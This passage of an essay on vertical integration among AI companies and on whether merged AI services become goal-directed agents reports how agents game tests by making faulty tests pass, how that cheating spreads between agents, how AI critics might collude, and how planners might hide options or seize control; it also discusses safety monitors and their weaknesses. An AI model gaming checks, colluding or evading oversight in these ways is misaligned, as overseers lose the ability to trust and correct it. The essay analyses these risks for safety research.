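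Cursor did not mention fear of its suppliers in its statement. This is weak evidence against hold-up, because Cursor was still buying models from OpenAI and had good reason not to complain about OpenAI in public. Access to computing power and rivalry with the leading model makers explain the purchase at least as well as hold-up does. Hold-up may still help explain why Cursor didn't rent the chips, because a company that has built its training around one set of chips can't easily move if the owner raises the rent.

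Two weeks after the sale closed, OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to stop supplying models to Cursor. It proposed to end access on 12 November, 76 days later, and said it would not provide future models in the meantime (*Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*). OpenAI's contract with Cursor allowed it to cancel within a limited period after a change of ownership.

OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service. It accused Musk's companies of having broken contracts in the past, and noted that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. The admission concerned distillation, which means training one model on another's output. OpenAI also mentioned its responsibility for how customers used Astra, its next model.

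The fear of copying is a reasonable explanation, and copying partly resembles hold-up. A model maker spends billions on training, and a customer who distils the model gets part of the benefit without paying for it. But OpenAI is an interested party describing its own motives. The Information's *OpenAI Pulls Its AI Models From SpaceX-Owned Cursor* describes the decision as an escalation of the feud between Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

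Rivalry and distrust of Cursor's new owner, including the fear of copying, seem to be OpenAI's main reasons for ending its supply to Cursor. Safety explains less, because OpenAI still sells models to other coding companies and gave Cursor the longest notice that the contract provided, though its refusal to supply newer models does fit the concern about Astra. Hold-up is the weakest explanation because OpenAI did not publicly offer to keep supplying Cursor for more money.

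Cursor still had a model to offer. It was already offering Grok 4.5, which it had built with SpaceX's AI division in July (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*). But the merger that secured this supplier also drove away another. The worked example leaves out this effect, which could easily change its answer. If ownership by the application maker gains 40 and separation gains 35, the merger is a mistake if driving away other suppliers loses more than 5.

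Mergers may also lead to more mergers. An independent application maker can buy from any model maker. Once several application makers have merged with model makers, each model maker has less reason to sell to its rivals' partners, and the remaining application makers have more reason to find a partner of their own. Two cut-offs in fifteen months are too few to show that this has started.

### Microsoft and OpenAI: a long contract instead of a merger

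Microsoft and OpenAI depended on each other more than Cursor and OpenAI did. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI since 2019, built data centres to train its models and used those models in its Copilot assistant. Either company could have seriously harmed the other by leaving. They managed that risk with contracts and a shareholding instead of a full merger.

An earlier agreement gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's technology only until OpenAI reached artificial general intelligence (AGI). A great deal of money therefore depended on a vague term and on a judgement in which OpenAI's board had a large say. In October 2025, the companies revised the agreement so that an independent panel would verify any claim that OpenAI had reached AGI. Even if the panel confirmed the claim, Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032.

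The rest of the agreement also reduced each side's ability to exploit the other. Microsoft would hold about 27% of OpenAI, so it would bear part of any loss it caused OpenAI. OpenAI's promise to buy another $250 billion of computing from Microsoft helped protect Microsoft's investment in data centres. In return, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing. Microsoft also gained the freedom to pursue general intelligence by itself or with others.

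Microsoft and OpenAI had also been looking for alternatives to each other. Microsoft had begun to train its own models, and in September 2025 it added Anthropic's models to Copilot. OpenAI had signed contracts with other computing suppliers. Hold-up theory predicts this behaviour, but rivalry would also have encouraged it, since both companies sell AI assistants to businesses.

The Windsurf case shows how a partner's broad rights can discourage a deal. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that OpenAI did not want Microsoft to have Windsurf's technology, which Microsoft could have accessed under its contract if OpenAI bought the company. In the ownership model, OpenAI had less reason to buy Windsurf because a partner could claim the benefit. Of these cases, the Microsoft partnership best supports hold-up as an explanation, and the companies responded with a more detailed contract.

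### Customers who can leave in hours

Model makers' pricing comes closer to textbook hold-up than the cut-offs do. Parekh (2026), in *Anthropic’s Hard Cap vs OpenAI’s Soft Touch*, cites managers at three software companies that commit to spending millions of dollars a year in return for a discount. The managers report that when an Anthropic customer reaches the usage limit in its contract, the discount ends, and the customer has to negotiate a new agreement or pay higher prices. By then the customer may have built its product around Claude.

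This worked badly with Replit, whose product helps people build software with AI. 智东西's *曝OpenAI拿下超6.7亿年单* (2026), a Chinese account of reporting by The Information, says that Replit had intended to stay with Anthropic, but Anthropic wanted a larger spending commitment before it would continue the old discount. OpenAI offered more than 30% off, and Replit moved most of its AI spending there under a contract worth over $100 million a year. Changing the code took a few hours and adjusting the product took a few days, less time than the talks with Anthropic.

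A supplier can extract little from a customer who can leave so quickly. Even if the move had taken 50 engineers a week, at $5,000 each, it would have cost $250,000, or 0.25% of a $100 million contract. Anthropic could charge a premium above that only to the extent that Claude suited Replit better or OpenAI's price was higher. Replit's investment was much less specific to its supplier than a newspaper press is.

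Replit may have been unusually well prepared to shift spending between suppliers, because it had already chosen one of OpenAI's cheaper models, Luna, for a free version of its product. Forlini (2026) reports in *Replit taps OpenAI's low-cost Luna model for new 'Free Mode'* that an 80% cut in Luna's price per token helped persuade it. A company that has already connected its product to two suppliers can shift spending between them much more easily than one starting from scratch.

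Rippling, which makes personnel software, also changed suppliers quickly. According to The Information's *Anthropic’s Margin is OpenAI’s Opportunity*, Anthropic's models did 57% of the coding work of hundreds of Rippling's engineers in May 2026 and OpenAI's did 16%. By late October OpenAI's share was 52%, and 智东西 puts Anthropic's at 18%. Rippling's switch is weaker evidence about application makers, because its engineers were using the models as tools and had already used both companies' models.

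These cases probably make switching look easier than it usually is, because customers who switch make news and those who accept a price rise because they are stuck do not. Palazzolo, in *It's Contract Renewal Season, But Some Customers Aren't Biting*, describes many large customers renegotiating their annual contracts in late 2026, but renegotiation can favour either side. Still, if the largest customers can change models within days, the fear of higher prices gives them little reason to merge with a supplier.

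### Wanting the customer's data

A model maker may also move into applications to learn from the work. In *From Chat Completions to an Agents API*, the agent developer Dennis Yurkevich argues that model makers are moving from selling text to selling finished work. They have a financial reason to do so, since companies spend far more on salaries than on software. But he thinks the training data is more valuable, because each piece of work that a customer accepts helps the model maker learn what good work looks like.

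Yurkevich cites no evidence from inside the model makers, so this is an informed guess. It fits Cursor fairly well, since millions of accepted and rejected suggestions would be useful to anyone training a coding model. A model maker could try to buy such data instead of the company that produces it. But the seller would have to reveal a lot about the data before the buyer could judge its value, and might not want to help a future competitor at any price.

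### Models that nobody outside can buy

Model makers could integrate more drastically by no longer selling their strongest models. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources for Axios and reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. Some people were debating whether to reserve future models for internal use. One proposal would keep the models inside the companies and let outsiders use them only through products for business, science, mathematics and other fields.

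Under that proposal, an independent application maker could not buy the best model at any price. Only the model maker could build applications with it, so one company would fill both roles without having to acquire another.

The employees' stated reason is safety, not hold-up. Yet the policy would also remove the model maker's competitors in applications, and many of the employees feared that executives would put profits first. One way to distinguish safety motives from commercial ones would be to check whether a company's own product teams face the same limits as outsiders. If a developer considers a model too dangerous for another company's coding tool but offers it in its own, it should be able to point to a control that the other company could not adopt.

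Neither company has announced such a policy. OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow releases. An Anthropic spokesperson replied, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

### Remedies short of a merger

Application makers can protect themselves most directly by working with several suppliers. In the worked example, separate firms gain only 35 because the application maker doesn't invest. Suppose it spends another 5 to make its product work with a second model, so that half of its gain would survive a break-up instead of a tenth. It would then keep 75, more than its total cost of 65, so it would invest. The joint gain rises to 70, more than the 40 from the best merger, because the model maker still has a reason to invest too.

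The calculation depends on how much of the product works with the second model. An application maker has to retest its product whenever either supplier changes a model, and designing for both may mean giving up features that only one provides. Shared protocols make a new model easier to connect, but it can still behave differently from the old one.

Access must also be on reasonable terms. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, notes that small firms can enter markets by using outside suppliers' models instead of training their own. It adds that the benefit to competition may depend on broad, affordable and non-discriminatory access. Having two suppliers offers little protection if both sell rival applications and would benefit from the customer's failure.

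Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, reduce the risk of hold-up because the developer can't take them back once a customer has a copy. They can also restrain prices even if few customers switch to them, because a model maker would lose business if it charged too much. Patience (2026) makes this argument in *Edition 15* about Meta, which released an open model with 816 billion parameters in October 2026, three days after it launched a stronger closed one. An open model gives an application maker a fallback that no rival can cancel, provided the licence allows the use and the company can afford the hardware.

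A long contract protects an investment only while it lasts and only against the events it covers. A fixed price offers limited protection if the supplier can delay access to new models or cap the number of requests. Cursor had worked with OpenAI for nearly four years, but their contract let OpenAI leave if Cursor's ownership changed. Such clauses are reasonable for the supplier, which agreed to sell to one company and may end up selling to another.

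Economists disagree about how far better contracts could solve the problem. Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole argued in 1999 that rational parties could write complex contracts to deal with events they couldn't describe in advance. Hart and Moore answered that these contracts fail if the parties can't commit not to renegotiate. AI companies renegotiate often, as Microsoft and OpenAI did, so the simpler protections probably matter more in practice.

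Reputation can enforce promises that no contract contains. Klein and colleagues thought the loss of future business was a major reason that firms keep their word. Let *G* be what a model maker could extract from one dependent customer, *L* the yearly profit it would then lose from others who heard about it, and *r* the interest rate. It does better to keep its word if

*L*/*r* > *G*

For example, suppose taking an extra $20 million from one customer would cost the model maker $3 million a year in other business. At an interest rate of 10%, that long-term loss has a present value of $30 million, so the model maker would lose by taking the money. OpenAI seemed aware of this risk when it gave Cursor the maximum notice, praised its team and promised to help the developers affected.

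Reputation protects customers less when their supplier is becoming a competitor. A model maker that expects its own applications to replace its customers' has less future business to lose, so *L* is smaller. It can also present each cut-off as a special case, as OpenAI did with Musk's companies, and hope that other customers don't expect the same treatment.

All four remedies also depend on someone outside the largest companies having a model good enough to compete. Open models and second suppliers could protect an application maker from a price rise, but they would not make up for a much stronger model that its rivals use and refuse to sell.

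## Does merging services create one goal-directed agent?

The theory of the firm can explain why a model maker might buy an application maker and who controls the software afterwards, but not whether the combined software pursues a goal. Common ownership doesn't even guarantee that the parts work together.

In *Vertical Integration and Input Flows*, Atalay, Hortaçsu and Syverson (2014) studied firms that own production chains in goods-producing industries. About half of the plants at the earlier stages of a chain reported no shipments to their firm's later-stage plants. For example, a firm might own both a steel mill and a door factory but sell all the mill's steel to other companies. Atalay and colleagues suggested that firms own such chains mainly to share intangible inputs, such as managers' know-how.

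Ownership still affects where goods go. *How Wide Is the Firm Border?* (Atalay, Hortacsu and colleagues, 2019) found that when a firm owned one more plant in a destination that could use its goods, shipments there rose as much as if the distance had fallen by 40%. The two findings are compatible, because a plant can favour plants with the same owner over comparable outside buyers and still do most of its business with outside buyers.

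AI companies may do the same. A company might buy a transcription service only to get its engineers or recordings, and never connect the service to anything else. But know-how moves more easily between AI services than between steel mills, because a developer can train one service on another's data or copy part of its model. A firm that buys services for their know-how may therefore end up integrating them technically, even if the services never exchange work.

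### Rational parts without a rational whole

Drexler complained that people who discuss AI safety often assume that a system made of rational agents must act as a single agent. He called the case for this "extraordinarily weak".

"Rational" here means making choices that meet certain consistency conditions. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose choices meet these conditions acts as though it were maximising the expected value of a utility function. A single service can meet them easily. For example, one that acts only once can't contradict itself. But Drexler noted that there is no standard way to combine the utility functions of several agents, and a group of individually consistent agents can make inconsistent choices.

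Suppose a company uses three services to choose between suppliers A, B and C. Each service judges them by a different standard:

| Service | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | A | B | C |
| Speed | B | C | A |
| Quality | C | A | B |

If the company decides by majority vote, the price and quality services choose A over B, the price and speed services choose B over C, and the speed and quality services choose C over A. The majority's preferences form a cycle, although each service's own preferences are consistent. No utility function can describe the company's choices, because it would have to give A a higher number than B, B a higher number than C, and C a higher number than A.

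The circle can also cost the company money. If the company starts with A and votes on one alternative at a time, it may switch to C, then to B, then back to A. If each switch costs $1,000, it will have spent $3,000 and still have A.

Drexler also thought that clients would often want services to disagree, for example when one criticises another's plan. Treating two such services as a single agent ignores the client's freedom to consult either. But he called the unintended emergence of agents "a real concern", because evolution built powerful agents out of simpler systems.

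### What the parts could gain by bargaining

A company that pays $3,000 to switch suppliers and ends up back with its original one has good reason to change how its services make decisions. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth showed that a system can avoid such waste without a single utility function. If each of the three services can veto a switch, the company keeps whichever supplier it started with and never pays to go in a circle.

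Wentworth argued that such a committee, where every member must agree to a change, can represent any non-circular preferences, at least when the number of options is finite. His main example was a financial market. Traders accept only deals that don't make them worse off, so nobody can drain the market's money by leading it through a circle of trades. But the market as a whole has no utility function, because its response to an offer depends on which traders are rich. That depends on what happened before, and the traders will never spontaneously agree to redistribute their wealth.

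Common ownership may matter after all. Services that belong to one company have no wealth of their own, so a merger removes the obstacle that Wentworth found in markets.

Four years later Wentworth decided that he had left something out. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he and David Lorell argued that the members of such a committee can do better by signing contracts with each other, and that the contracts push the committee towards a single utility function. Their example is a pizza that John and David have to share. Either can veto a change of topping, and they value three of the toppings as follows:

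| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

Suppose they are equally likely to start with mushroom or anchovy. If they start with mushroom, somebody offers anchovy, and John vetoes it. If they start with anchovy, somebody offers pepperoni, and David vetoes it. They always keep what they started with, so David averages 2 points and John 1.5. If they both promise in advance not to use those vetoes, they end up with anchovy half the time and pepperoni half the time, so David averages 2.5 points and John 2. As a pair, they now rank pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom, as one person might.

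If they started with anchovy three times in four, the same deal would leave David worse off. Wentworth and Lorell's solution is to choose at random, when John and David sign the contract, whether each promise is binding. In this case John's promise should always bind and David's should bind one time in three. They will then have anchovy as often as before, and pepperoni as often as they used to have mushroom.

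Wentworth and Lorell claimed that such a gain exists whenever a group agrees that one option beats another but doesn't agree on how either compares with a third. The group has a reason to keep signing contracts until a single utility function describes its choices. The supplier committee has no such gain available, because its three services don't all agree on which is better in any pair of suppliers.

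The argument needs several assumptions, most of which Wentworth and Lorell listed as potential problems. John and David must expect the same offers, or they may not find odds that suit them both. Their negotiation must not break down. They also have to look ahead when they sign the contract but consider only the current pizza when they trade. If they always look ahead, the value of a topping will change as they learn what other people want to swap, and the contract will need to allow for that.

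The philosopher Elliott Thornley raised a different objection in 2023. An agent with gaps in its preferences can avoid being led to a worse outcome without filling those gaps, as long as it remembers what it has turned down and never accepts anything worse. This answers the claim that such an agent must sooner or later harm itself, but following the rule doesn't secure the half a point that John and David each gain from their contract.

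A more basic problem is that most AI services can't make agreements. Drexler pointed out that a fixed function, such as a trained translation model, cannot negotiate or adapt its behaviour to another system's purpose. But Wentworth and Lorell mention that a designer or a training process can remove the inconsistency by adjusting the services' preferences beforehand. The company choosing a supplier could do this in a few minutes by giving price, speed and quality fixed weights and adding up the scores.

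Wentworth and Lorell also challenged most economists' view that real markets have no single utility function. If the economists are right, somebody could earn a fee by arranging the missing contracts. Coase's work suggests that nobody does because arranging them may cost more than the parties would gain. AI agents that negotiate very cheaply would weaken this explanation, which gives some support to Millidge's idea that dense trade could produce a higher-level agent. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) also says that group agents might emerge from markets of AI services, because specialists have to coordinate.

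Even if all this bargaining takes place, it only makes preferences consistent and doesn't create the open-ended goals that worry safety researchers. John and David's contract gives them a utility function for pizza toppings. It removes waste from a decision they were already making together, but gives them no new goals, such as owning a restaurant.

### An overseer with bounded helpers

In *Comments on CAIS*, Ngo accepted that developers could keep many services bounded and short-sighted, but he doubted that they could do so with an overseer, the service that directs the others. An overseer needs a broad understanding of the world to combine services for an unfamiliar task. It also has to carry out complex plans and monitor the results, so Ngo thought its developer would probably need to train it over very long episodes, the stretches of activity that a developer scores as a whole. This concern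 does not depend on services bargaining with each other.

The length of an episode affects which plans score well. Suppose an orchestrator runs a furniture shop and can spend $1,000 on a list of customers that will bring in an extra $200 of profit a month. If the developer scores three months of profit, buying the list loses $400. Over a year it gains $1,400, so training will favour the purchase. Longer episodes reward other early spending in the same way, including spending on computing power or wider access to the company's accounts.

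Each service that the orchestrator calls could remain bounded. For example, one could stop after finding the list and another after writing an advertisement. Ngo argued that a goal-directed overseer could use such services to achieve its own goals, because if the services work well, some combination of them can do most complex tasks.

He guessed Drexler would reply that developers could build the overseer from bounded services too, much as Drexler's later "agency architecture" does. The dispute would then be about how well this overseer competes with one trained as a single system. The experiments with orchestrated teams don't settle this, because they compared scores on separate tasks, not performance at managing a business over many months.

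A planning service might also recommend a goal-directed overseer that nobody asked for. *Tools want to become agents* notes that an AI system is itself an unusually useful resource for people who ask it for the best plan, so the best plan may be to put the system in charge. A reader objected that a system told to do one thing and stop would not create an agent that carries on. The post's defenders replied that the system could stop after suggesting a plan that puts it in charge. The reply is logically correct, but as with Dai's planning service, the danger depends on whether anyone checks the plan before carrying it out.

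Ngo's argument is stronger than the argument from bargaining because it needs only one goal-directed part. It is also conditional, since he wrote that the overseer may be dangerous if it is goal-oriented. Training over long episodes makes a goal-oriented overseer more likely, but it is a separate question whether a system trained on an objective will pursue that objective.

### Services that learn from one final score

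The reader of Shah's summary who imagined several services sharing one language model also considered joint training, in which errors in the final results flow back through a whole network of services and adjust every part of it. The reader conjectured that such a network would be equivalent to some agent that maximises a utility function, but doubted that real services would form so neat a network, partly because some of them create new services.

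Being equivalent to some goal-directed agent is a very weak condition. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) point out in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* that anything maximises a utility function that gives every outcome the same number. A brick fits this description, but the description doesn't help predict what the brick will do. They therefore require an agent's policy to change in at least some circumstances. They count a group as one agent if treating it as one correctly predicts how the group responds when somebody changes its members or its surroundings.

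Their main example supports a version of the conjecture. An actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning, has an actor that chooses actions and a critic that predicts how much reward each action will bring. The actor's objective is to get a high prediction from the critic, and the critic's is to predict accurately, so neither has the objective of getting the reward itself.

Suppose the reward is sales, and the actor can choose between an honest advertisement that sells 10 chairs and a misleading one that sells 15. An accurate critic predicts these sales, so the actor chooses the misleading advertisement. If a new law cuts the misleading advertisement's sales to 5 and both parts retrain, the actor will switch to the honest one. In both cases, the two parts together choose the advertisement that sells most. Jørgensen and colleagues proved that a simple actor-critic system,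 which makes one decision and whose parts both respond as well as possible, is equivalent to a single agent that maximises the reward.

The result also explains why checking the parts of such a system separately can miss an incentive. Researchers use diagrams of cause and effect to check whether an AI system has an incentive to influence its surroundings. When they apply the usual check to the actor and the critic separately, neither seems to have one, but the pair does because influencing the surroundings can raise the reward. A developer who inspects jointly trained services one at a time could make the same mistake.

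The proof assumes that both parts respond perfectly in every situation, but real training covers only a limited range of them. Lauro Langosco and colleagues showed the effect of this limit in 2022 with a video game that rewards the player for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the trained system often ran past it to the far right. The system still behaved as if it had a goal, but a different one from the goal its developers had rewarded.

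Training can also raise a system's score without giving its parts any goal. After joint training, the speech recogniser in the telephone translation product may still only turn sound into vectors.

Jørgensen and colleagues also proved a result that seems to favour Drexler, though it is less reassuring about language-model agents than it first appears. A group cannot be an agent in their non-trivial sense if every part keeps the same policy whatever happens around it, provided that the description of the group preserves every difference in what the parts observe. A group of fixed functions would meet the first condition. But a fixed policy can still be very flexible. An orchestrator that is no longer being trained can read last week's sales figures and change its plans, and this may still count as one unchanging policy under the theorem.

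### How much direction people have handed over

These arguments concern what a system might do if people let it direct the work, and some companies already let AI do this to a considerable extent. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" roughly means that Claude did most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervised. Claude led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work, and did none of it fully autonomously.

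IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and grouped them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude studied how people and AI systems carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated the degree of automation on a scale devised by Epoch AI. Because Claude was judging its own contribution, the exact figure may be off, but the direction of such a large change is probably right.

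The estimate measures how much work is delegated to Claude, not whether that work forms a unified agent. If Claude leads 260 tasks out of 1,000, those may be 260 separate jobs that people chose, each ending when Claude finishes it. To tell whether a more unified system is forming, we would need to know who chooses the next task and whether one task's results automatically start another.

Evidence from coding suggests that people were still mostly in charge in early 2026. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent between October 2025 and April 2026. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it.

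Claude is also getting better at choosing what to do. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic compared how well Claude and human researchers chose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. If this continues, companies will have less reason to keep people in charge of planning, as Ngo predicted for chief executives. A company could then end up with an AI system directing its research without having decided to build a unified agent.

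### Tests for a shared goal

A group's abilities are poor evidence that it has a goal. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) distinguishes dangerous capabilities that emerge in a group from dangerous goals that emerge in one. For instance, a service that finds flaws in software and another that writes programs may together be able to break into a network that neither could enter alone, but someone or something still has to direct them to do it.

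Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to measure goal-directedness separately from ability. They asked how fully a model uses the abilities it has on the task in its instructions:

goal-directedness = (*R* − *R*<sub>0</sub>)/(*R*\* − *R*<sub>0</sub>)

*R* is the model's actual score, *R*<sub>0</sub> is the score from acting at random, and *R*\* is the score it would get by making full use of its abilities. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using a slightly inaccurate measuring tool. Suppose random choices give a tower of 15 cm, the model's measuring skills would allow 18 cm, and it actually builds 17 cm. Its goal-directedness is then two-thirds.

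Everitt and colleagues estimated *R*\* by testing each skill separately. The eight models they tested, all available by early 2025, measured blocks less often when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Most of the models were not fully goal-directed, and urging one to "really go for it" helped only somewhat. Models that scored higher on one task tended to score higher on the others too, which suggests the measure captures a real property of the models. Current models are far more capable, so the method is now more useful than the scores.

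The measure would suit a collection of services quite well, since researchers could test each service alone and then measure how much of that ability the combined system retains. But it covers only the goal that the user specifies. A translation service could get a perfect score even if it does nothing further once the translation is finished. A system that had learned a different goal in training might score badly because it was pursuing that goal instead.

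Researchers can also look inside a model. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines behavioural tests, including controlled changes to the agent's surroundings, with probes of the model's internal representations. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) is more sceptical of such measures. Observers have some freedom in choosing which goal to attribute to a system, but some attributions predict behaviour much better than others, and researchers can check which ones do.

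Jørgensen and colleagues ran this kind of check on five simulated countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country voted on how much to pollute. The researchers then changed how much the citizens valued pollution and tried to predict the new results by treating each country as one agent. Compared with predicting no change, this method cut the error by 88.6% when countries used the median vote, and by 95.0% when voters were charged for the costs their votes imposed on others. When a randomly chosen citizen decided for each country, the method did 9.3% worse than predicting no change.

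How a group combines its members' preferences can therefore determine whether it behaves like an agent, as it did for the three supplier services. But a prediction of no change is easy to beat, so a fairer comparison for AI services would be with a model that assumes each service is just doing its own job.

Researchers could make this comparison with the orchestrator whose client told it to win customers in Japan. They could disable the service that makes its telephone calls and see which model better predicts what happens next. A mere collection of services would probably report the failure and wait, while a goal-directed system would switch to email or hire a call centre. Replacing the orchestrator while keeping the services would help show whether the goal depends on the orchestrator or the services. Researchers could also tell the system that the job is finished and leave it running with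 money in its budget, which a bounded system should leave unspent.

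## What integration does to the safety case for service architectures

A set of services may never develop a goal of its own, but merging them can still remove controls that made services attractive in the first place. Drexler described many such controls, most of which fall under five headings:

| Feature | How it limits harm | Main threat |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded tasks | A service gains nothing by acting beyond its job | Unified agency |
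| Limited information | A service can't use what it never received | Technical integration |
| Readable communication | People can see what the parts ask of each other | Technical integration |
| Independent checks | One system can expose another's mistakes | Common ownership |
| Human choice of strategy | People choose a plan before any system carries it out | Unified agency |

He thought these features would make general agents easier to control, without solving the problem completely.

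### Bounded tasks and human choice

A system optimised for a bounded task gains nothing from later or more distant effects. Drexler thought penalising computation, which keeps a system narrow, would also discourage elaborate plans that reach a harmless goal by harmful means.

Buying a translation company does not change what its developers trained the software to do. Joint training may not change this much either, but it gives every part the same final objective. Each part still has a short task if the developer of the telephone translation product scores each finished call. But if the developer scores whether customers renew a yearly subscription, training will favour anything the parts can do to win renewals, perhaps including translations that flatter the customer. Unified agency damages the safety case most, because a system with a lasting goal treats each finished task as a step towards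 that goal.

When AI systems suggest strategies for people to choose from, Drexler wanted them to list the costs, benefits and risks without steering the choice. Suppose a planning system considers 1,000 plans and shows a manager five. The manager makes the final decision, but the system has already ruled out 99.5% of the options. This filtering is fairly harmless if the system has no stake in the result. A system with its own goal could leave out every plan that would cut its budget, and the manager might not notice. Common ownership and joint training don't take away the manager's authority, although common ownership leaves more decisions to fewer managers.

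### Information and messages between services

Drexler's proposed boundary controls work even if the networks inside are opaque, because a service can't pass on information it never had. Overseers can also watch which services a system calls. A system that organises food production would normally call services for preparing and delivering food. If it calls one that synthesises neurotoxins, the overseers should investigate.

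Common ownership leaves these controls available, though an owner may pool databases that separate companies would have kept apart. Technical integration does more harm. Shah told Drexler that services would become more opaque the more closely developers integrated them, making it harder to work out what information a service lacks or to notice malicious behaviour. He concluded that the safety features of CAIS would no longer apply, because the services would not be modular enough. His point holds even if the services keep separate names, owners and contracts.

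In the telephone product, a separately trained speech recogniser sends text to the translator, and an auditor can read it. After joint training, the recogniser might send a vector instead. A 100-character sentence takes 800 bits as plain text, while a vector of 1,000 numbers at 16 bits each takes 16,000. The vector has room for the sentence and much else, such as signs of the caller's age or health, which could be included without anyone deciding to include them.

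Drexler suggested training another network to look for a particular kind of information in such vectors. If that network finds none, the information probably isn't there. He limited this test to vectors that aren't designed to hide their contents, so it is a weak safeguard against a system that has learned to deceive. A stronger safeguard is to control what information enters the jointly trained group. The telephone product can't leak medical records that none of its parts has received. Technical integration therefore leaves a boundary around the group but removes most of the useful boundaries inside it.

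### Independent checks

Engineers often ask several teams for proposals and pay others to find faults in them. Drexler thought this would work for superhuman AI systems too, provided they didn't collude to deceive people. He argued that collusion is easier among a few similar systems that deal with each other repeatedly and can see each other's actions. He therefore recommended using many different systems, some to propose answers and some to criticise them. Each would receive only the information its task required and keep no memory between problems.

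The safety case depends on the systems being different from one another. If three reviewers each miss a dangerous flaw 10% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss it in one case in a thousand. But if they are copies with the same blind spot, all three may miss it in one case in ten.

Common ownership threatens the variety of AI critics because an owner can save money by using one model for everything, and may not want harsh criticism of its own product. The owner could still pay for varied critics, but outsiders would have to trust that it had done so. A company staffed by AI systems may also lose the accidental check that disgruntled employees provide in human companies. A comment under *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* quotes Bostrom's observation that an AI project would have no such employees for anyone to bribe into becoming informants.

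Separate ownership doesn't guarantee independence either, since competing companies can all rent the same model. The other kinds of integration can also weaken the checks. A critic trained jointly with the system it reviews may learn to approve whatever raises their shared score, and a critic that shares the other system's goal is less likely to object.

### Cheating that spreads between separate agents

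Separate agents can behave worse together than alone, even without merging. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, most of which ran on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed it. Agents were told not to write code aimed at particular tests, and to report any task they couldn't complete as specified. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for instance by returning the wrong answer for that one input.

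When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file that showed each teammate's code from the previous round and whether the automatic tests had accepted it. In the first round, when the file was still empty, 33% cheated. Vaid traced the increase to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

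A low rate of cheating among lone agents is therefore less reassuring than it looks. If each of 16 agents independently has a 7% chance of cheating, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.93<sup>16</sup> ≈ 69%

If an automatic test accepts that cheat, most of the others may copy it.

Catching a cheat did not always stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the code cheated. The rejected code still showed them how to pass the test. Warnings from honest agents worked best when they came early. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the file contained no verdict on the cheat, compared with 82% if it already listed the cheat as accepted.

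Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code from six neighbours, but no verdicts. Each network contained one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents. After three further rounds, 30% of agents were cheating when the planted honest agents stayed silent, and 12% when they posted warnings. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest.

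There were exceptions. On the second problem given to the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw that a cheat had been accepted. A developer's choice of model can therefore matter more than how the team is arranged. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

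These agents were only weakly separate. Most were copies of one model, and they worked in repeated rounds and could see each other's code. Drexler said similar conditions make collusion easier. Seeing each other's code let the method of cheating spread, but the agents weren't colluding, since each could cheat without help.

Another of Vaid's experiments suggests that limiting what agents carry over from earlier work reduces cheating. When agents moved on to a new problem in the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Together, the experiments are strong evidence against relying on tests of one agent at a time, and they give some support to Drexler's advice to limit what services share. However,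 limiting sharing makes it harder for teams to build on each other's work.

### Narrow parts, general abilities

Bounded parts can also combine into a system whose abilities nobody planned. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, argues that artificial general intelligence may first appear as a "patchwork" of narrower agents that delegate work to each other. With enough different skills, such a network might be able to do almost anything a person can. A better orchestrator could suddenly connect the agents this way. The network might hire people for narrow jobs while setting the objectives itself.

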